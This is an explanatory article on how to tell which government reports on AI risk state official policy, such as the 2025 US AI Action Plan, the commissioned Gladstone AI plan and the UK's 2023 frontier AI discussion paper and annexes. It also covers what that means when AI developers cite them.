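# Government AI risk reports: which state official policy, which do not, and what follows when developers cite them

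## What counts as a government's own position

Governments publish many reports on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI), but not all of them represent the government's own position. Officials write some, and academics and private firms write others, for a fee or at a minister's invitation. Quite a few carry a *disclaimer*, a notice that the report does not represent the views of a particular person or body, often the government that published it.

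Whether a report states a government's own view matters beyond lawyers and civil servants because AI developers cite these reports. They do so in *safety frameworks*, published documents that explain how they will assess and manage severe risks from their models, and in *model documentation*, which describes a single model, how the developer tested it and where it falls short. Leading firms set out their safety policies for the summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, according to the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* page. Most of the reports concern *frontier AI*. The British government defined this as highly capable general-purpose models that can do a wide variety of tasks and that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day, and its officials used that definition in *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* (2023).

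Two action plans on AI have nearly the same name, but only one is US government policy. In 2024 Gladstone AI, a private company, wrote an "action plan" on advanced AI for the US State Department, which disowned the views in it. In July 2025 the White House released *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*, written by three of the President's senior officials, as administration policy. A developer can correctly cite the 2025 plan, but not the Gladstone plan, as the position of the US government. The 2025 plan is still not a legal requirement.

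### Authorship, standing and binding force

Readers who make these mistakes have usually run three questions together: who wrote the document, who stands behind it, and whether it binds anyone.

A report's *expert authority* is the reason to believe it that comes from its authors, their evidence and the review it went through. Its *standing* is what a government commits itself to through the report, which may be the report's truth, its recommendations, or neither. A report states an *official position* only if someone entitled to speak for the government presents the view as the government's own. A civil servant may write a research paper in office hours without anyone presenting its conclusions as the government's. A report has *official authority* if a government stands behind it, and *legal authority* only if a law, a regulator or a court gives it effect.

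Whether a law requires an agency to write a document is a separate question from whether anyone must follow it. In a 2020 law, Congress told the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the standards body of the US Commerce Department, to create an AI Risk Management Framework. The House Science Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026) explains in its background to a hearing that the framework is voluntary.

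### Policy without law: the 2025 American plan

President Trump stated the policy before anyone had written the plan. In a one-sentence section of Executive Order 14179 (Federal Register, 2025), he declared it "the policy of the United States" to sustain and enhance American dominance in AI. He gave three of his advisers (for science and technology, for AI and crypto, and for national security) 180 days to submit an action plan. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, names the authors as Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy; David Sacks; and Marco Rubio, the Secretary of State, who was also serving as national security adviser. In remarks quoted in Katten's *White House Reveals AI Action Plan*, Rubio credited the President with "commissioning" the plan. That is fair in ordinary English, but a commissioned report in the stricter sense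 comes from outsiders, and Rubio was one of the authors.

Nobody is required to follow the plan, however. Most of it consists of short statements of aim, each with a list of "Recommended Policy Actions" for federal agencies. The law firm Latham & Watkins counts more than 90 of these, and its *President Trump's AI Action Plan* (2025) calls the plan "not a formally binding document", one that requires nothing specific of agencies or private companies. The American Action Forum, a think tank, counts 103 actions in *The AI Action Plan* and argues that the steps meant to protect innovation will be unenforceable unless Congress acts. That argument does not extend to the whole plan, since agencies can do a good deal with their existing powers and budgets. For example, the House Science Committee reports that the National Science Foundation opened up to $100 million of funding for laboratories that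 scientists can run remotely, in line with one of the recommendations.

Federal purchasing of AI shows how a recommendation can become binding. The plan recommended that federal bodies contract only with developers of large language models (the kind of AI behind chatbots) whose systems are objective and free of "top-down ideological bias". On the day of the plan's release, Trump signed three executive orders that put parts of it into effect, including one on this recommendation, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". The orders bind agencies, as Latham & Watkins point out. The President's budget office had 120 days to issue guidance, and agency heads then had 90 days to adopt procedures, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *White House Releases Action Plan Outlining America’s Path to Global AI Leadership* (2025). The order also directs agencies to write the rule into new contracts. These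 contracts require the vendor to guarantee compliance and to pay for removing its model if the agency cancels over a breach, but a developer has no obligation until it signs one.

Trump's January order contains the President's instructions to his officials. It ends with a standard clause under which it creates no right that anyone can enforce in court against the United States, so a company cannot sue on the basis of the order.

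The introduction to the administration's July 2025 plan, which CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2025) reprints with comments by the think tank's researchers, promises "clear policy goals for near-term execution by the Federal government". The goals are the administration's own, but each action remains a recommendation until an agency takes it up. CSET says the key proposals are "just that". One of them would have NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation lead evaluations of frontier systems for national security risks, in partnership with their developers. A developer may fairly cite this as the administration's view of what the centre ought to do, but not as a duty on companies to hand over their models or as proof that any evaluation took place.

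The government's later conduct confirms that the plan is official. In an order launching a science programme called the Genesis Mission, reproduced in Ballotpedia's *Executive Order* (2025), Trump listed "implementing America's AI Action Plan" among his administration's actions. In January 2026 a House subcommittee held a hearing on the plan as the President's AI strategy. Its members asked what legislation Congress should pass to support the plan, which they probably would not have asked if it were already law. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI laws and policies, marks the plan "enacted", a word better suited to a statute, though the archive's editors add that the plan applies mainly to government and not to the private sector.

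### How the British government labels its publications

British officials distinguish publications that state government policy from those that do not by assigning each one a type on GOV.UK, the government's website. The site's guidance for editors, *Publications*, defines these types, five of which matter for reports on AI.

| Publication type | What editors use it for | What the type settles |
|---|---|---|
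| Policy paper | Publications that explain the government's position, such as white papers, strategies and action plans | The government holds the view; the type gives it no legal force |
| Independent report | Reports that the government commissioned and non-government organisations wrote | Outsiders wrote it |
| Research and analysis | Analyses, evaluations, research reports and surveys | Neither the author nor the standing |
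| Guidance | Handbooks and other documents that offer advice | Readers may decline the advice |
| Statutory guidance | Guidance that the relevant users must follow | It binds those users |

The document types are based on different criteria. "Policy paper" indicates a document's official standing, "independent report" indicates who wrote it, and the distinction between guidance and statutory guidance concerns binding force. "Research and analysis" indicates none of these, because editors may use it for work that government conducted or commissioned, or for work independent of government. DSIT, the department responsible for technology, put that label on *Frontier AI*, its 2023 discussion paper. Only a separate sentence on the paper's landing page states that it is not policy.

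The label is weak evidence of a report's status when officials wrote it. The guidance tells editors to file the government's own reports as "policy paper" or "research and analysis", not as independent reports. A department that chose "research and analysis" could have chosen "policy paper", which suggests that it did not mean to announce a position. This inference depends on the department having filed the report correctly. The guidance justifies the types on practical grounds: users cannot find a document of the wrong type, and its page may wrongly go into "history mode", which marks content from an earlier government. GOV.UK's page *Document type* also places independent reports in a group named "research", so readers who browse by group will see them alongside the government's own reports.

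Sometimes the label is misleading. After the first day at Bletchley, the British government published summaries of the roundtables and filed them as a policy paper. But the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) carries a notice that the UK published the summaries as chair of the summit, "not as a UK government policy document". When a label and a notice conflict, the notice deserves more trust because someone wrote it for that document rather than choosing it from a list.

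Two papers published on 13 January 2025 show the system working as intended. One was the entrepreneur Matt Clifford's plan for AI, an independent report with 50 recommendations. Peter Kyle, then the Secretary of State for technology, had commissioned it in July 2024, as he told MPs in the UK Parliament's *Publication of the AI Opportunities Action Plan and the Government Response* (2025). The other was the government's response, published as a policy paper. Clifford's plan has several features that readers could mistake for signs of official policy. DSIT's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025) is Crown copyright, opens with a foreword by the Secretary of State, and bears the number CP1241, which shows that he formally presented it to Parliament. But the recommendations became the government's own only through the response. In the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* response, the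 Prime Minister, Keir Starmer, wrote that he was "happy to endorse it and take the recommendations forward".

### Who can state policy in the United States

In the United States, whether a statement is official policy depends more on the office of the person making it. The President can declare national policy in a sentence, as Trump did in January 2025, and government officers can declare it within their own fields. Outside experts cannot, even if they are eminent and the government formally appointed them.

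The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 generally limits advisory committees to giving advice. The U.S. Code (2010) defines an advisory committee as any committee, board, commission, panel, task force or similar group that a statute creates, or that the President or an agency creates or uses, to obtain advice or recommendations. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Advisory Committees* describes such bodies as one of the few formal ways for private citizens to take part in federal policymaking. In the Act's findings, now in the U.S. Code's *Title 5—Government Organization and Employees*, Congress declared that the committees' function "should be advisory only". Section 1008(b) of the same title makes this a rule: committees serve "solely for advisory functions" unless a statute or presidential directive specifically provides otherwise. Decisions on what to do and what policy to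 express, on any matter a committee reports on, rest "solely" with the President or a federal officer.

The exception appears only in the first sentence, so on a plain reading Congress or the President can give a committee a further job without authorizing it to speak for the government.

The Act pairs this lack of power with some independence. When Congress sets up a committee by law, it is supposed to ensure that the advice reflects the members' "independent judgment" and that neither the appointing authority nor any special interest improperly influences it. People whose judgement the government may not steer are poorly placed to speak for it.

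The Act does not apply to committees of the Central Intelligence Agency or the Federal Reserve. Its definition also leaves out committees that the National Academy of Sciences creates, and does not mention firms that write reports under contract. Being outside the Act frees a group from its procedures but does not give it authority to set policy, because a contractor or an academician is still neither the President nor a federal officer. A task force of the House of Representatives published 89 recommendations on AI in December 2024, many of them close to what the White House proposed seven months later. The task force's report is not official policy either, because Congress makes policy by passing laws.

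Official positions also expire, so a citation of "the government's position" is incomplete without a date. Trump's January order told his advisers to review everything agencies had done under President Biden's AI order and identify whatever conflicted with the new policy, so that agencies could suspend, revise or rescind it. In Britain, the summaries of the Bletchley roundtables now carry a banner naming the Sunak government, which left office in 2024.

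### Commissioned, government-written, convened and endorsed reports

A government can be linked to a report on AI risk in several ways. It can ask outsiders to write a *commissioned report*, usually for pay. The Gladstone and Clifford plans are both commissioned reports, and what GOV.UK calls an "independent report" is nearly the same thing. Officials or a government institute draft a *government-written report*, which may state policy, as the 2025 American plan does, or may not, like the British discussion paper of 2023. Independent experts write a *convened report* after one or more governments bring them together and support their work. The leading example is the International AI Safety Report, which reviews the scientific evidence on general-purpose AI and its risks.

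*Endorsement* can follow any of these origins. A government endorses a report when it adopts some or all of the content as its own, as Starmer did with Clifford's recommendations. It may do so on the day of publication or years later. *Backing* is weaker. A minister who pays for the experts' secretariat, or who welcomes their report in a speech, publicly supports the work without adopting their conclusions.

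A report can therefore need two descriptions. Clifford's plan is a commissioned report that the British government endorsed, so a developer who mentioned only the commission would understate its standing. With the Gladstone plan, the temptation is to overstate it.

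## Commissioned reports: the Gladstone AI action plan

A government that commissions a report chooses the question, usually pays for the work, and may introduce the authors to officials they could not have reached on their own. The authors write the text and draw the conclusions, and the government is free to reject both. British ministers responded publicly to Clifford's plan, but the State Department appears to have published no response to Gladstone AI's plan, which it received in February 2024.

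### How the State Department came to ask

Gladstone AI was then a four-person company that briefed government employees on AI. Its founders were Jeremie and Edouard Harris, brothers who had earlier run an AI start-up, and Mark Beall, a former Defense Department official. The Harrises had been briefing US officials since 2021. Much of what the public knows about the commission comes from their account in TIME's *U.S. Must Move ‘Decisively’ to Avert ‘Extinction-Level’ Threat From AI*. They said that officials at the early briefings agreed the risks were significant but told them another team was responsible for dealing with them.

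Late in 2021 the brothers found the State Department's Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation, which works with other agencies on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Jeremie Harris and Beall briefed the bureau. In October 2022 it invited bids for a report that could inform a decision on adding AI to the risks it monitors, and Gladstone won the contract.

So the bureau had not yet decided that AI belonged on its list, and the company it hired had already been telling it about the danger. This is not improper, since officials often learn of a new problem from specialists, who are then well placed to bid for the work. But it makes the commission weaker evidence that the bureau had become worried independently. Jeremie Harris described the order of events a little differently in GZERO Media's interview *Avoiding extinction*, saying that the team at State already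 "recognized the importance of AI scaling up" when Gladstone came across them.

beSpacific's *An Action Plan to increase the safety and security of advanced AI* quotes a description, apparently Gladstone's own, that dates the commission to October 2022, while TIME and GZERO Media date it to November. The tender probably went out in October and the award followed in November. Either way, the bureau commissioned the report before ChatGPT's release at the end of November, so it was not reacting to the public excitement that followed.

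### The contract and the work

TIME put the contract at $250,000, "according to public records", but the award is hard to trace. Sweetspot's *GLADSTONE.AI, INC*, a profile in a directory of federal contractors, lists three awards to the company, all from the Department of the Air Force and none from State. It also dates the company's registration as a federal contractor to 1 March 2023, months after the commission. The State Department may have paid through another firm, or Gladstone may have held an earlier registration, but both explanations are guesses. Without the award record, the figure depends on TIME's reading of it.

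According to the plan itself, *Defense in Depth* (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2024), its development took thirteen months and drew on conversations with more than two hundred people. They included American, British and Canadian government officials, staff of the large cloud providers and AI safety organisations, and "formal and informal contacts" at the leading AI companies. Counting back thirteen months from delivery puts the start in January 2023, but VentureBeat dates it to October 2022.

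A private think tank could have paid for most of this, but it would have struggled to get the same access to government. Jeremie Harris told GZERO Media that Gladstone held workshops for experts on weapons of mass destruction from across the US agencies and had them "red-team" the analysis and recommendations, meaning attack them to find weak points. This is a reason to take the plan more seriously as expert work, but it does not show that the officials agreed with the final text, because people who criticise a draft may still dislike the final version. The executive summary does not describe the objections or how Gladstone answered them.

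Gladstone delivered a 247-page document to the department on 26 February 2024, according to TIME. The company, not the department, published the plan on 11 March and later gave its length as 280 pages.

### The notice on the cover, and what officials said

According to the notice on its first page, the action plan "was produced for review by the United States Department of State". Gladstone prepared it, and "the contents are the responsibility of the authors", whose views "do not reflect the views of" the department or of the US government as a whole.

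"For review" identifies the department as the plan's intended reader, but does not show whether the department had finished reading the plan or approved it. The notice is dated 26 February, the day the plan was delivered, so it can hardly be the department's verdict on the finished document. It records whose views the plan expressed from the outset, and is not a sign that officials studied the recommendations and rejected them.

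A State Department official confirmed to CNN that the department had commissioned the report, according to Egan's *AI could pose ‘extinction-level’ threat to humans and the US must intervene*. The official said the department constantly assesses how AI fits with its goal of protecting US interests at home and abroad, and stressed that the report did not represent the views of the US government. This remark adds the government's own confirmation to the notice, which Gladstone printed in its own document. However, Egan did not name the official, and the department did not answer several requests from TIME. Some coverage attributed the plan to the government anyway. TweakTown, for example, called it "The US State Department report".

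### What the authors proposed, and who could have acted on it

The plan concerns two dangers: people using advanced AI as a weapon or to build weapons, and loss of control, in which a future system becomes so capable that it escapes all human efforts to contain its effects. The plan groups its proposals into five "lines of effort", three of which would create new rules.

The Gladstone AI action plan recommends that the executive branch set up interim safeguards within one to three years. These would include an observatory to track developments in advanced AI, mandatory safety rules for developers, a task force to oversee the rules, and controls on the supply chain for advanced AI. Over four years or more, the plan recommends that Congress create a Frontier AI Systems Administration with the power to make rules and license developers, and establish criminal and civil liability for harm that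 AI causes. It also proposes writing the safeguards into international law, with an International AI Agency to check that countries comply. The remaining recommendations cover emergency preparation and federal funding for safety research.

TIME reported that the Gladstone AI action plan recommends that Congress outlaw training models with more than a certain amount of computing power. It suggests that the proposed new agency might set the limit just above what developers had used for GPT-4 and Google's Gemini. Companies would need the government's permission to train and deploy models above a lower limit. The plan also recommends that officials urgently consider banning the publication of powerful models' weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves, with prison as a possible penalty.

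The State Department could have done little of this by itself, because only Congress can create a licensing agency or new crimes. Even if the department had endorsed the whole plan, the main domestic proposals would still have required legislation.

The closest thing to a reply came from White House spokesperson Robyn Patterson. Asked about the plan, she told CNN that President Biden's executive order on AI was the "most significant action any government in the world has taken" on the technology's promise and risks, and that the administration would urge Congress to pass bipartisan legislation. In the quoted remarks, she neither accepted nor rejected any of Gladstone's proposals. Greg Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, told TIME that the government was "extremely unlikely" to adopt the proposed ban on large training runs, because its policy was to use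 computing thresholds to trigger extra monitoring and regulatory requirements, not to forbid anything.

TIME also asked the department whether the bureau had added AI to its list of monitored risks, and got no answer. The plan was commissioned to inform that decision, so the most direct evidence of its effect is missing.

The bureau took up one part of the subject later in 2024. The U.S. Department of State's *Mitigating Proliferation Risks Posed by Artificial Intelligence Enabled Molecular Models*, a call for funding proposals due in November, offered $4 million for work on AI systems that design chemicals and biological molecules. Citing articles in academic journals, officials wrote in the call that models for finding new medicines can also find potential weapons, some of them about as potent as nerve agents. They told applicants to build on principles from the G7 and the Organisation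 for Economic Co-operation and Development. The call's background and objectives do not mention Gladstone. The department issued another call under the same title, with a deadline of 21 July 2026, through a bureau now named Arms Control and Nonproliferation. The danger that AI will help people make weapons had evidently become a regular concern of the office that awards the money. It is unclear whether Gladstone contributed to this.

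In other respects federal policy moved away from the plan. According to AGORA's editors, the administration's own action plan of July 2025 encourages innovation by removing regulations and supports open-source AI, whereas Gladstone wanted licences and limits on publishing weights. Both plans support research to make AI systems safer or easier to understand, but many other proposals do too, so the overlap is poor evidence of influence. The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* describes Executive Order 14409, on AI innovation and security, as a significant shift in the federal approach. Crediting Gladstone with any of that shift would require a document connecting the two.

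### What a reader can check

Since the government does not vouch for the plan, readers have to judge it on its expert authority, and they cannot see some of the evidence. The executive summary's bibliography has fourteen items: five press articles, four documents from AI companies, an academic paper, a Twitter post, Senate testimony, and two entries for sections of the authors' own *Deliverable 2*, a 2023 survey of AI technologies.

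Harris and colleagues rely on that survey at important points. They cite it first among four sources for their opening claim, that AI is creating risks comparable to those of weapons of mass destruction. It is their only source for the claim that poor security at AI companies could let someone steal the most advanced systems and use them against the United States. Building on their own earlier work is reasonable in a long project, but citing it does not give the reader independent support for these claims.

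The interviews raise a similar difficulty. Egan quotes a passage in which "one individual at a well-known AI lab" predicts that the open release of a certain next-generation model would be "horribly bad". He also reports that Gladstone asked experts at leading AI companies for their private estimates of the chance that an AI incident would have "global and irreversible effects" during 2024. The answers ran from 4% to 20%, though Gladstone warns that they were informal and probably subject to significant bias. People who criticise their employers have good reasons to stay anonymous, but outsiders then have to trust that Gladstone chose and reported the conversations fairly. The commission would help only if someone in the department had examined the interview notes, and there is no sign that anyone did.

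The Gladstone action plan acknowledges some of these limits. It says that some of its recommendations "may be flawed and should be vetted by relevant subject-matter experts", and that the timescale and degree of the risk are highly uncertain. Gladstone expects regulators to set their own thresholds. It also calls the plan "the most complete framework proposed so far", which is a claim about breadth, and a broad plan could still contain many mistakes. The call for vetting comes after the workshops with government experts, so Gladstone evidently did not regard those sessions as enough.

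Gladstone's interests also bear on its expert authority, though they don't refute the plan. Jeremie Harris told VentureBeat that the government needed advice on AI risk that was "independent of big tech or groups with ideological biases". In a press release of June 2024, Gladstone AI (2024) described itself as a for-profit company with mainly government revenue that deliberately avoids venture capital and donations. This protects it from pressure by AI developers, but it also means that the company makes its money by briefing and training officials. One of the plan's recommendations, as TIME noted, is that the government should invest heavily in educating officials about AI. Beall had left the company by the time the plan was published, and on the day of publication he launched a political action committee to campaign for AI safety legislation.

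The June press release also shows how a commission can serve as a credential. In announcing a policy guide for Congress drawn from the plan, Gladstone introduced itself as the author of "the first U.S. government-commissioned action plan" in its field. The word "commissioned" is accurate. The release included praise from Steve Bunnell, a former senior adviser at the Department of Homeland Security, who said that the Gladstone team had brought that department's leadership up to speed on advanced AI. Bunnell had worked for a different department and was praising the team's briefings, so his remarks did not commit the State Department to the plan.

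### A report from the department's own advisers

A private company signed the Gladstone action plan, so it is easy to distinguish the author from the government. The distinction is harder to see with the International Security Advisory Board, a standing committee of outside experts that advises the Secretary of State. The Under Secretary for Arms Control and International Security sponsors and oversees the board. In October 2022, the month of the Gladstone tender, the State Department asked the board to study how AI affects arms control, nonproliferation and verification (checking that countries keep their agreements). The board finished its report a year later.

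Nextgov's *AI can help predict nuclear threats, but also develop others faster* (2023) quotes a warning that AI "is likely to lower barriers to biological and chemical weapons development". The department itself announced the report on the day of its release. According to ExecutiveGov, the department said the board had written it at the request of the Under Secretary, Bonnie Jenkins.

| | Gladstone plan | Advisory board's report on AI |
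|---|---|---|
| Who asked for it | The nonproliferation bureau, by tender | The Under Secretary, by request to the board |
| Who wrote it | Three authors at a private company | Independent experts on a standing committee |
| Length | 247 pages | 68 pages |
| Who announced it | Gladstone, in March 2024 | The department, in November 2023 |
| Whose views it states | The authors' | The board's |

The board's report has the same standing as Gladstone's, although every feature of it seems to bring it closer to official policy. It carries a disclaimer that its views "do not represent official positions or policies of the Department of State". The wording is routine, and also appears in the International Security Advisory Board's *Report on Deterrence in a World of Nuclear Multipolarity* (2023). The report would have the same standing without the disclaimer, because the board falls under the Federal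 Advisory Committee Act and its job is to advise.

The board's report also fits two of the categories. The department convened the experts by setting up the board and commissioned the report by giving them a question. This overlap is harmless because neither act involves agreeing with the answer. The department also appointed the members and made the announcement, but the members reached the conclusions.

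The department can supervise funded work more closely than either report suggests. Under the 2024 funding call, it may make awards on terms that let officials advise on methods, assess milestones every quarter, and comment on or clear work plans and other deliverables, partly to keep projects in line with the administration's priorities. Work done on those terms would be harder to describe as purely the authors' own. But an official who clears a deliverable has accepted it as satisfactory work under an agreement, and the department would still have to adopt its conclusions before they became the government's position.

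### Whether a commission shows official concern

One can reasonably argue that the Gladstone commission shows the US government was worried about advanced AI. Bureaus do not usually pay for thirteen months of work on dangers they think imaginary. This one asked for the work before ChatGPT made AI a popular subject, and experts from several agencies gave their time to the workshops. In the description that beSpacific quotes, the department wanted an assessment of the "proliferation and security risk from weaponized and misaligned AI", which suggests it thought the risk might be real. The request to the advisory board in the same month strengthens the case, since two separate inquiries are unlikely to reflect only one official's personal interest.

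The objection is that this shows only that the government had a question. The bureau wanted help with a decision, and the answer could have been no. Officials also commission studies to rule out a danger, or to have something on file if a minister or a member of Congress asks. The sum of $250,000 is modest for a federal department, and is a sixteenth of what the same bureau later offered for work on molecular models alone.

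The objection is right about the plan's conclusions but goes too far about the concern. A bureau that asks whether a danger belongs on a list of monitored threats, next to nerve agents and nuclear material, already takes it somewhat seriously. But only one bureau had that concern, in the autumn of 2022, before Gladstone wrote the plan, so it can't count as support for anything in the plan. Someone who cites the commission as evidence that Washington believed AI could cause human extinction mistakes the bureau's interest in the question for agreement with Gladstone's answer.

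The department's 2024 funding call is better evidence of official concern, because in it the department described the danger in its own name and offered $4 million to reduce it. The call is about AI models that design molecules and does not support Gladstone's warnings about loss of control.

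## Government-written reports that are not policy: the UK's 2023 frontier AI discussion paper

A government can publish a report written by its own officials without endorsing the conclusions. Readers naturally assume that it does endorse them, and they are often right, since the report has no outside authors responsible for its conclusions, as a commissioned report does. But a department can act much like a university press, which can publish two books that contradict each other because it vouches only that they are worth reading. The comparison is slightly generous to the department, which employs its authors and can tell them to rewrite.

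A department that publishes a paper is responsible for producing it competently and in good faith, but publication alone does not make the paper's conclusions the government's. In October 2023 British officials published three papers on AI risks together, each with a different notice or none. The papers show how much a document's status depends on the wording of its notice.

### The discussion paper and its reviewers

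DSIT published *Frontier AI* on 25 October 2023 to inform discussions at the Bletchley Park summit a week later. The paper covers what frontier AI could do at the time, how it might improve, and what risks it might bring. It groups the risks into societal harms, misuse and loss of control, after a chapter on conditions that could make all of them worse, such as the lack of safety standards.

The acknowledgements list no authors, only eight reviewers: Alexander Babuta, Yoshua Bengio, Paul Christiano, Sara Hooker, William Isaac, John McDermid, Arvind Narayanan and Irene Solaiman. In a disclaimer directly below, DSIT states that the paper "does not represent a policy position of HMG" (His Majesty's Government) or the views of the reviewers, "who only provided comments for consideration". Readers therefore cannot infer that Bengio, a Turing Prize winner, agreed with any particular sentence. The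 review still adds to the paper's expert authority, because eight specialists had the chance to catch mistakes, but the acknowledgements do not record which comments DSIT accepted.

DSIT described catastrophic loss of control, the most dramatic risk in the paper, as hypothetical and "hotly disputed", so even a government that adopted the whole paper would commit itself to fairly little on that risk. DSIT also said it had concentrated on evidence for risks and called the paper "by no means conclusive". Much of the text reports what experts believe and where they disagree.

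One sentence in the introduction fits badly with the disclaimer: "The UK government believes more research into AI risk is needed." DSIT went on to say that the paper's purpose was to explain why. The officials were most likely reporting a view the government already held. That November, the government set up its own institute to test AI models, which is hard to explain if it did not hold that view. It is therefore fair to attribute the belief to the British government of 2023, but setting up the institute is better evidence for it than a sentence in a paper that carries a general disclaimer.

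### Three annexes, three notices

DSIT attached two annexes to the paper in 2023 and a third in April 2025. The Government Office for Science (GO-Science), which supports the government's chief scientific adviser, wrote Annex A on future risks after consulting more than fifty experts between April and September 2023. The annex opens with the line "Not a statement of government policy." In the sixth paragraph, GO-Science added that the annex was not "a policy paper" because it did not set out policy responses. GO-Science also hoped readers would challenge "our conclusions".

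These two remarks mean different things. A report can be "not policy" because the government has not adopted its conclusions, or because it recommends no action. Annex A is "not policy" in both senses. The difference matters because some government reports recommend nothing but state findings that the government fully stands behind.

The notice may also have let GO-Science write more frankly. GO-Science observed that many of the experts who expected artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most mental tasks) soon had a commercial interest in saying so, and that such incentives were "highly likely" to influence what industry figures said in public and in private. Ministers might have been reluctant to say this just before hosting the leading AI companies at Bletchley.

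Unlike its companion papers, the UK government's *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)* contains no statement about policy, and neither does the original PDF. Annex B names no author. It "draws on" intelligence assessments, among other sources, and uses the phrase "we assess", as intelligence analysts do. A scale at the end gives numerical meanings for its terms. "Unlikely" means a chance of 25 to 35 per cent, and "almost certain" means 95 per cent or more. Annex B therefore did not dismiss the possibility that generative AI would fully automate computer hacking by 2025 when it judged this unlikely.

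The intelligence sources give the annex more expert authority, because analysts may know things that outsiders do not, but they do not give it more official authority. Intelligence staff advise ministers, who are free to reject the advice, and the annex drew on their assessments alongside published research and expert opinion without reproducing them. The secrecy also makes the annex harder to check, because the discussion paper has more than 270 footnotes while Annex B has none, and nobody outside government can tell which of the annex's judgements depend on intelligence and which on news reports.

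It is unclear whether the disclaimer was left out of Annex B deliberately. DSIT's landing page carries a notice that "this discussion paper" is not government policy, but it is debatable whether this covers the annexes. The government's press release sometimes used "discussion paper" for the whole publication and sometimes for the main part alone. The omission seems to mean little, because the judgement that AI will "almost certainly" keep lowering the barriers for less skilled attackers appears in Annex B and, nearly word for word, in the main paper, which has the disclaimer. If the omission made the judgement official, the government would have published the same judgement as both official and unofficial on the same day. Annex B can accurately be described as "a British government assessment of October 2023", but it is no longer current because it looked no further than 2025.

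GO-Science wrote Annex C, a set of five scenarios for AI in 2030, to feed into the summit, but DSIT did not publish it until 28 April 2025, when a different party was in government. The contents page of the PDF, GO-Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024), carries the line "This is not a statement of government policy". The web version opens without it, so a person who cites the web page could easily miss the notice. GO-Science also had reason not to present the scenarios as the government's expectations, because it wrote them "policy off", leaving out anything the British government might do, so that departments could test ideas against them. It said it would be "implausible" to imagine the government doing nothing before 2030. Digital Policy Alert's database entry, *Government Office for Science published AI 2030 Scenarios report*, nevertheless logged the annex as "guidelines for policymakers"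 that included recommendations.

Government departments have made considerable use of the scenarios, although the scenarios are not official policy. GO-Science replaced them in June 2026 with *AI Scenarios 2030*. In its foreword, the chief scientific adviser, Angela McLean, wrote that departments had used the earlier set to stress-test policies, and she hoped that the new set would become "a shared baseline for cross-government thinking". The new document is also headed "This is not a statement of policy." That heading is compatible with such use, because a department can prepare for a scenario without predicting it.

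Some of the new findings are stronger than the old ones. In 2023 GO-Science wrote that there was too little evidence to rule out an existential threat from future frontier AI, and that many experts thought one highly unlikely. In 2026 one of its key findings was that AI could cause serious and "potentially even existential" harms without government intervention, though it declined to estimate how likely any scenario was. DSIT and AISI, the government's AI testing institute, both worked on the new document. The change reflects what government scientists and their collaborators concluded, and because the document carries the same kind of notice as before, it does not show a hardening of the British government's position.

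| Document | Written by | Published | Notice about policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discussion paper | No author named; DSIT published it | October 2023 | Not a policy position, nor the reviewers' views |
| Annex A, future risks | GO-Science | October 2023 | Not a statement of government policy |
| Annex B, generative AI to 2025 | No author named | October 2023 | None in its text |
| Annex C, scenarios for 2030 | GO-Science | April 2025 | In the PDF, but not at the head of the web version |
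| Updated scenarios | GO-Science, with AISI and DSIT | June 2026 | Not a statement of policy |

### "Officially publishes"

The government's announcement gave the report more weight than its disclaimers did. According to the 26 October 2023 press release *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously*, the UK government "officially publishes" a report on frontier AI for the first time, drawing on sources that included intelligence assessments. Michelle Donelan, then technology secretary, said that Britain had become the first country "to formally summarise the risks". The release called the report a discussion paper but did not mention that it was not policy.

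Both adverbs describe official acts by the government, which published and summarised, but neither adverb makes the conclusions the government's own. The credit to intelligence sources should also be narrowed, because the press office applied it to the whole report but mentioned intelligence only for Annex B when it listed the three parts.

The press release does contain official positions from people entitled to state them. The Prime Minister, Rishi Sunak, was to say in a speech that day that AI "brings new dangers and new fears", and that the responsible course was to address them head on. The government added that understanding and dealing with the risks was in the country's long-term interest. A developer who wants to show that the British government took AI risk seriously in 2023 should cite these statements rather than the discussion paper. The definition of frontier AI is also official,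 since Annex A calls it "the government's chosen definition". The forecasts, the ranking of risks and the accounts of what experts thought are not official.

The paper also did not commit ministers to any remedy. CIR Magazine's *Report warns AI could worsen cyber threat* (2023) reported the warnings alongside the government's promise not to "rush to regulate".

Publishing the paper implied that officials had done the work properly and that the result was a fair account of expert opinion at the time. Ministers took credit for being first in the world to summarise the risks, so the notice that spared them from answering for the summary may look too convenient, and this complaint has some merit. Donelan could hardly have been proud of a summary she thought was wrong, and no disclaimer would have excused officials for including known falsehoods. But publication did not imply that ministers had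 weighed the paper's surveys of machine learning researchers, some of which gave human-level AI a better than one in ten chance by 2035, and accepted the odds.

GOV.UK also labels the documents differently. The press release now has a banner marking it as published under the Sunak government. The discussion paper has no such banner, and DSIT could add an annex to it under Sunak's successor. Policy statements go out of date faster than evidence reviews when the government changes, although evidence in this field also ages quickly.

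### The Bletchley roundtables: the label against the notice

The summaries of the first day's discussions at Bletchley are the hardest 2023 case to classify. They are labelled a "policy paper" but carry a notice that they are not UK policy, and their contents show why the notice is more reliable than the label.

There were eight roundtables, and British officials discussed the points in each summary with the session's chair. A Canadian minister chaired the session on misuse, Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences chaired the one on unpredictable advances, and Singapore's Josephine Teo chaired the one on loss of control. The two chairs who held office in the British government were Donelan, who led the session on what developers should do, and McLean, who led the one on the role of scientists. The summary of Teo's session includes the suggestion that governments might restrict, or even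 pause, some frontier development. It would be odd to read that as either British or Singaporean policy.

The UK government's summary of the session Donelan chaired reports what participants said and does not set policy. It includes the view that company safety policies are "just the baseline" and do not replace the need for governments to set standards and regulate, which fits poorly with a promise not to rush to regulate. Donelan could state policy on AI whenever she chose, so she had easier ways to adopt that view as government policy if she wanted to.

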